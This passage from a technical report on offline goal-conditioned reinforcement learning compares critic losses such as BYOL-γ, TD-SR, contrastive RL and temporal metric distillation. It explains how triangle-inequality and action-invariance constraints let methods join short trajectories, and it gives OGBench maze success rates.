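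They compared BYOL-γ with two other losses that shape the encoder of an imitation policy. Temporal representation alignment (TRA) is Monte Carlo contrastive learning. TD-SR uses the bootstrapped squared-error loss for successor measures, with the recorded behaviour as its target policy. Across eight OGBench datasets, the average success rate was 35% for BYOL-γ, 32% for TD-SR, 27% for TRA and 26% for imitation alone. TD-SR did better than BYOL-γ in the two ant mazes that don't use camera images but worse in the two humanoid mazes.

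### Building the triangle inequality into the network

A route from P to T through M can be no shorter than the shortest route from P to T. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, build this fact into the network. In their method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), the critic's score is a negative distance, and the architecture guarantees that

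$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z).$$

On a fixed route, each step adds $-\log\gamma$ to the distance, or 0.105 with $\gamma=0.9$, so the step from P to M is 0.105 away from M. If the recorded behaviour at M continues to T half the time, the distance from M to T is $-\log(0.5\times0.9)=0.80$. The Monte Carlo loss pushes T infinitely far from P, but the triangle inequality joins the trajectories because it prevents the network from representing a distance above $0.105+0.80=0.90$ as long as the network keeps the other two distances.

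The result still reflects the recorded behaviour at M. A second constraint, action invariance, sets the distance from a state to each action available there to zero. The route can then use the better exit from M, and its length falls to 0.21. The distances without and with action invariance correspond to values of 0.41 and 0.81. Myers and colleagues count time from the present state, so dividing by $\gamma$ gives the values in this report's convention, 0.45 and 0.9. The triangle inequality handles the new combination of start and goal, and action invariance handles the change of policy.

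TMD still bootstraps, because the triangle inequality accounts for only one route at a time. If an action leads at random to one of two states, and both lead to the goal, the true probability of reaching the goal is the sum over both routes. A third constraint therefore makes the distance from a state-action pair consistent with the model's own distances from the possible next states. This backup averages over those next states and does not search for the best next action. Myers and colleagues prove that the three constraints together recover the optimal distances, even in random environments, provided that the data cover all states and actions and the constraints hold exactly.

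OGBench's "stitch" datasets give a common test for many of these methods. Their trajectories span at most four maze cells, while the test goals are farther away. All numbers are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Bootstraps over time? | AntMaze, large | Humanoid maze, medium | Humanoid maze, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning | Yes | 7.5 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Contrastive RL | No | 10.8 | 36.2 | 4.0 |
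| TRA | No | 11 | 45 | 5 |
| TD-SR | Yes | 23 | 42 | 11 |
| BYOL-γ | No | 19 | 51 | 13 |
| Contrastive metric distillation | No | 29.0 | 64.8 | 9.3 |
| TMD | Yes | 37.3 | 68.5 | 23.0 |

Short trajectories hurt contrastive RL. In the same large AntMaze, it succeeds 82.7% of the time with OGBench's "navigate" data, which contain longer trajectories. But bootstrapping alone doesn't solve the problem, since implicit Q-learning, which uses bootstrapping, does worse than contrastive RL in all three mazes.

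Contrastive metric distillation, an earlier method that combines Monte Carlo contrastive learning with the triangle inequality, beats contrastive RL by a wide margin without any backup. TMD's additional constraints help most in the large humanoid maze, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the backup from that of action invariance. When Myers and colleagues removed either constraint in a point maze with random teleports, success fell to about the level of contrastive RL. The full method reached only 29.3% there, compared with 31.5% for plain imitation and 44.4% for implicit value learning, a bootstrapped method.

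Small differences in the table mean little because the results come from two research groups, and Lawson and colleagues report the best of four loss weights for each maze. The benefit of the triangle inequality also depends on the task. In the box-moving grid, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that contrastive metric distillation did worse than contrastive RL. They suspect that letting distance depend on direction adds needless complexity there, because every journey takes as long in reverse.

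*Geometric Time Score Estimators* compares the critics on point-maze data with broad coverage. It measures how well each critic's ranking of 16 actions, for each pair of state and goal, correlates with the true future-state density under the recorded behaviour. For nearby goals, contrastive RL and TMD both reach a correlation of 0.56. For distant goals, contrastive RL falls to 0.14 and TMD to 0.30, while BYOL-γ has 0.16. Two bootstrapped methods, forward-backward representations and TD-JEPA, score lower, at 0.00 and 0.08. The time score estimators reach 0.55. This test puts TMD at a disadvantage because TMD is designed to estimate distances under the optimal policy, not the recorded behaviour.

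Joining many pieces in a row is still largely unsolved. In OGBench's giant AntMaze with short trajectories, TMD succeeds 2.7% of the time and contrastive RL never does. Lawson and colleagues estimate that reaching the most distant goals in the giant mazes requires joining about eight trajectories, and none of the methods they tested reached those goals.
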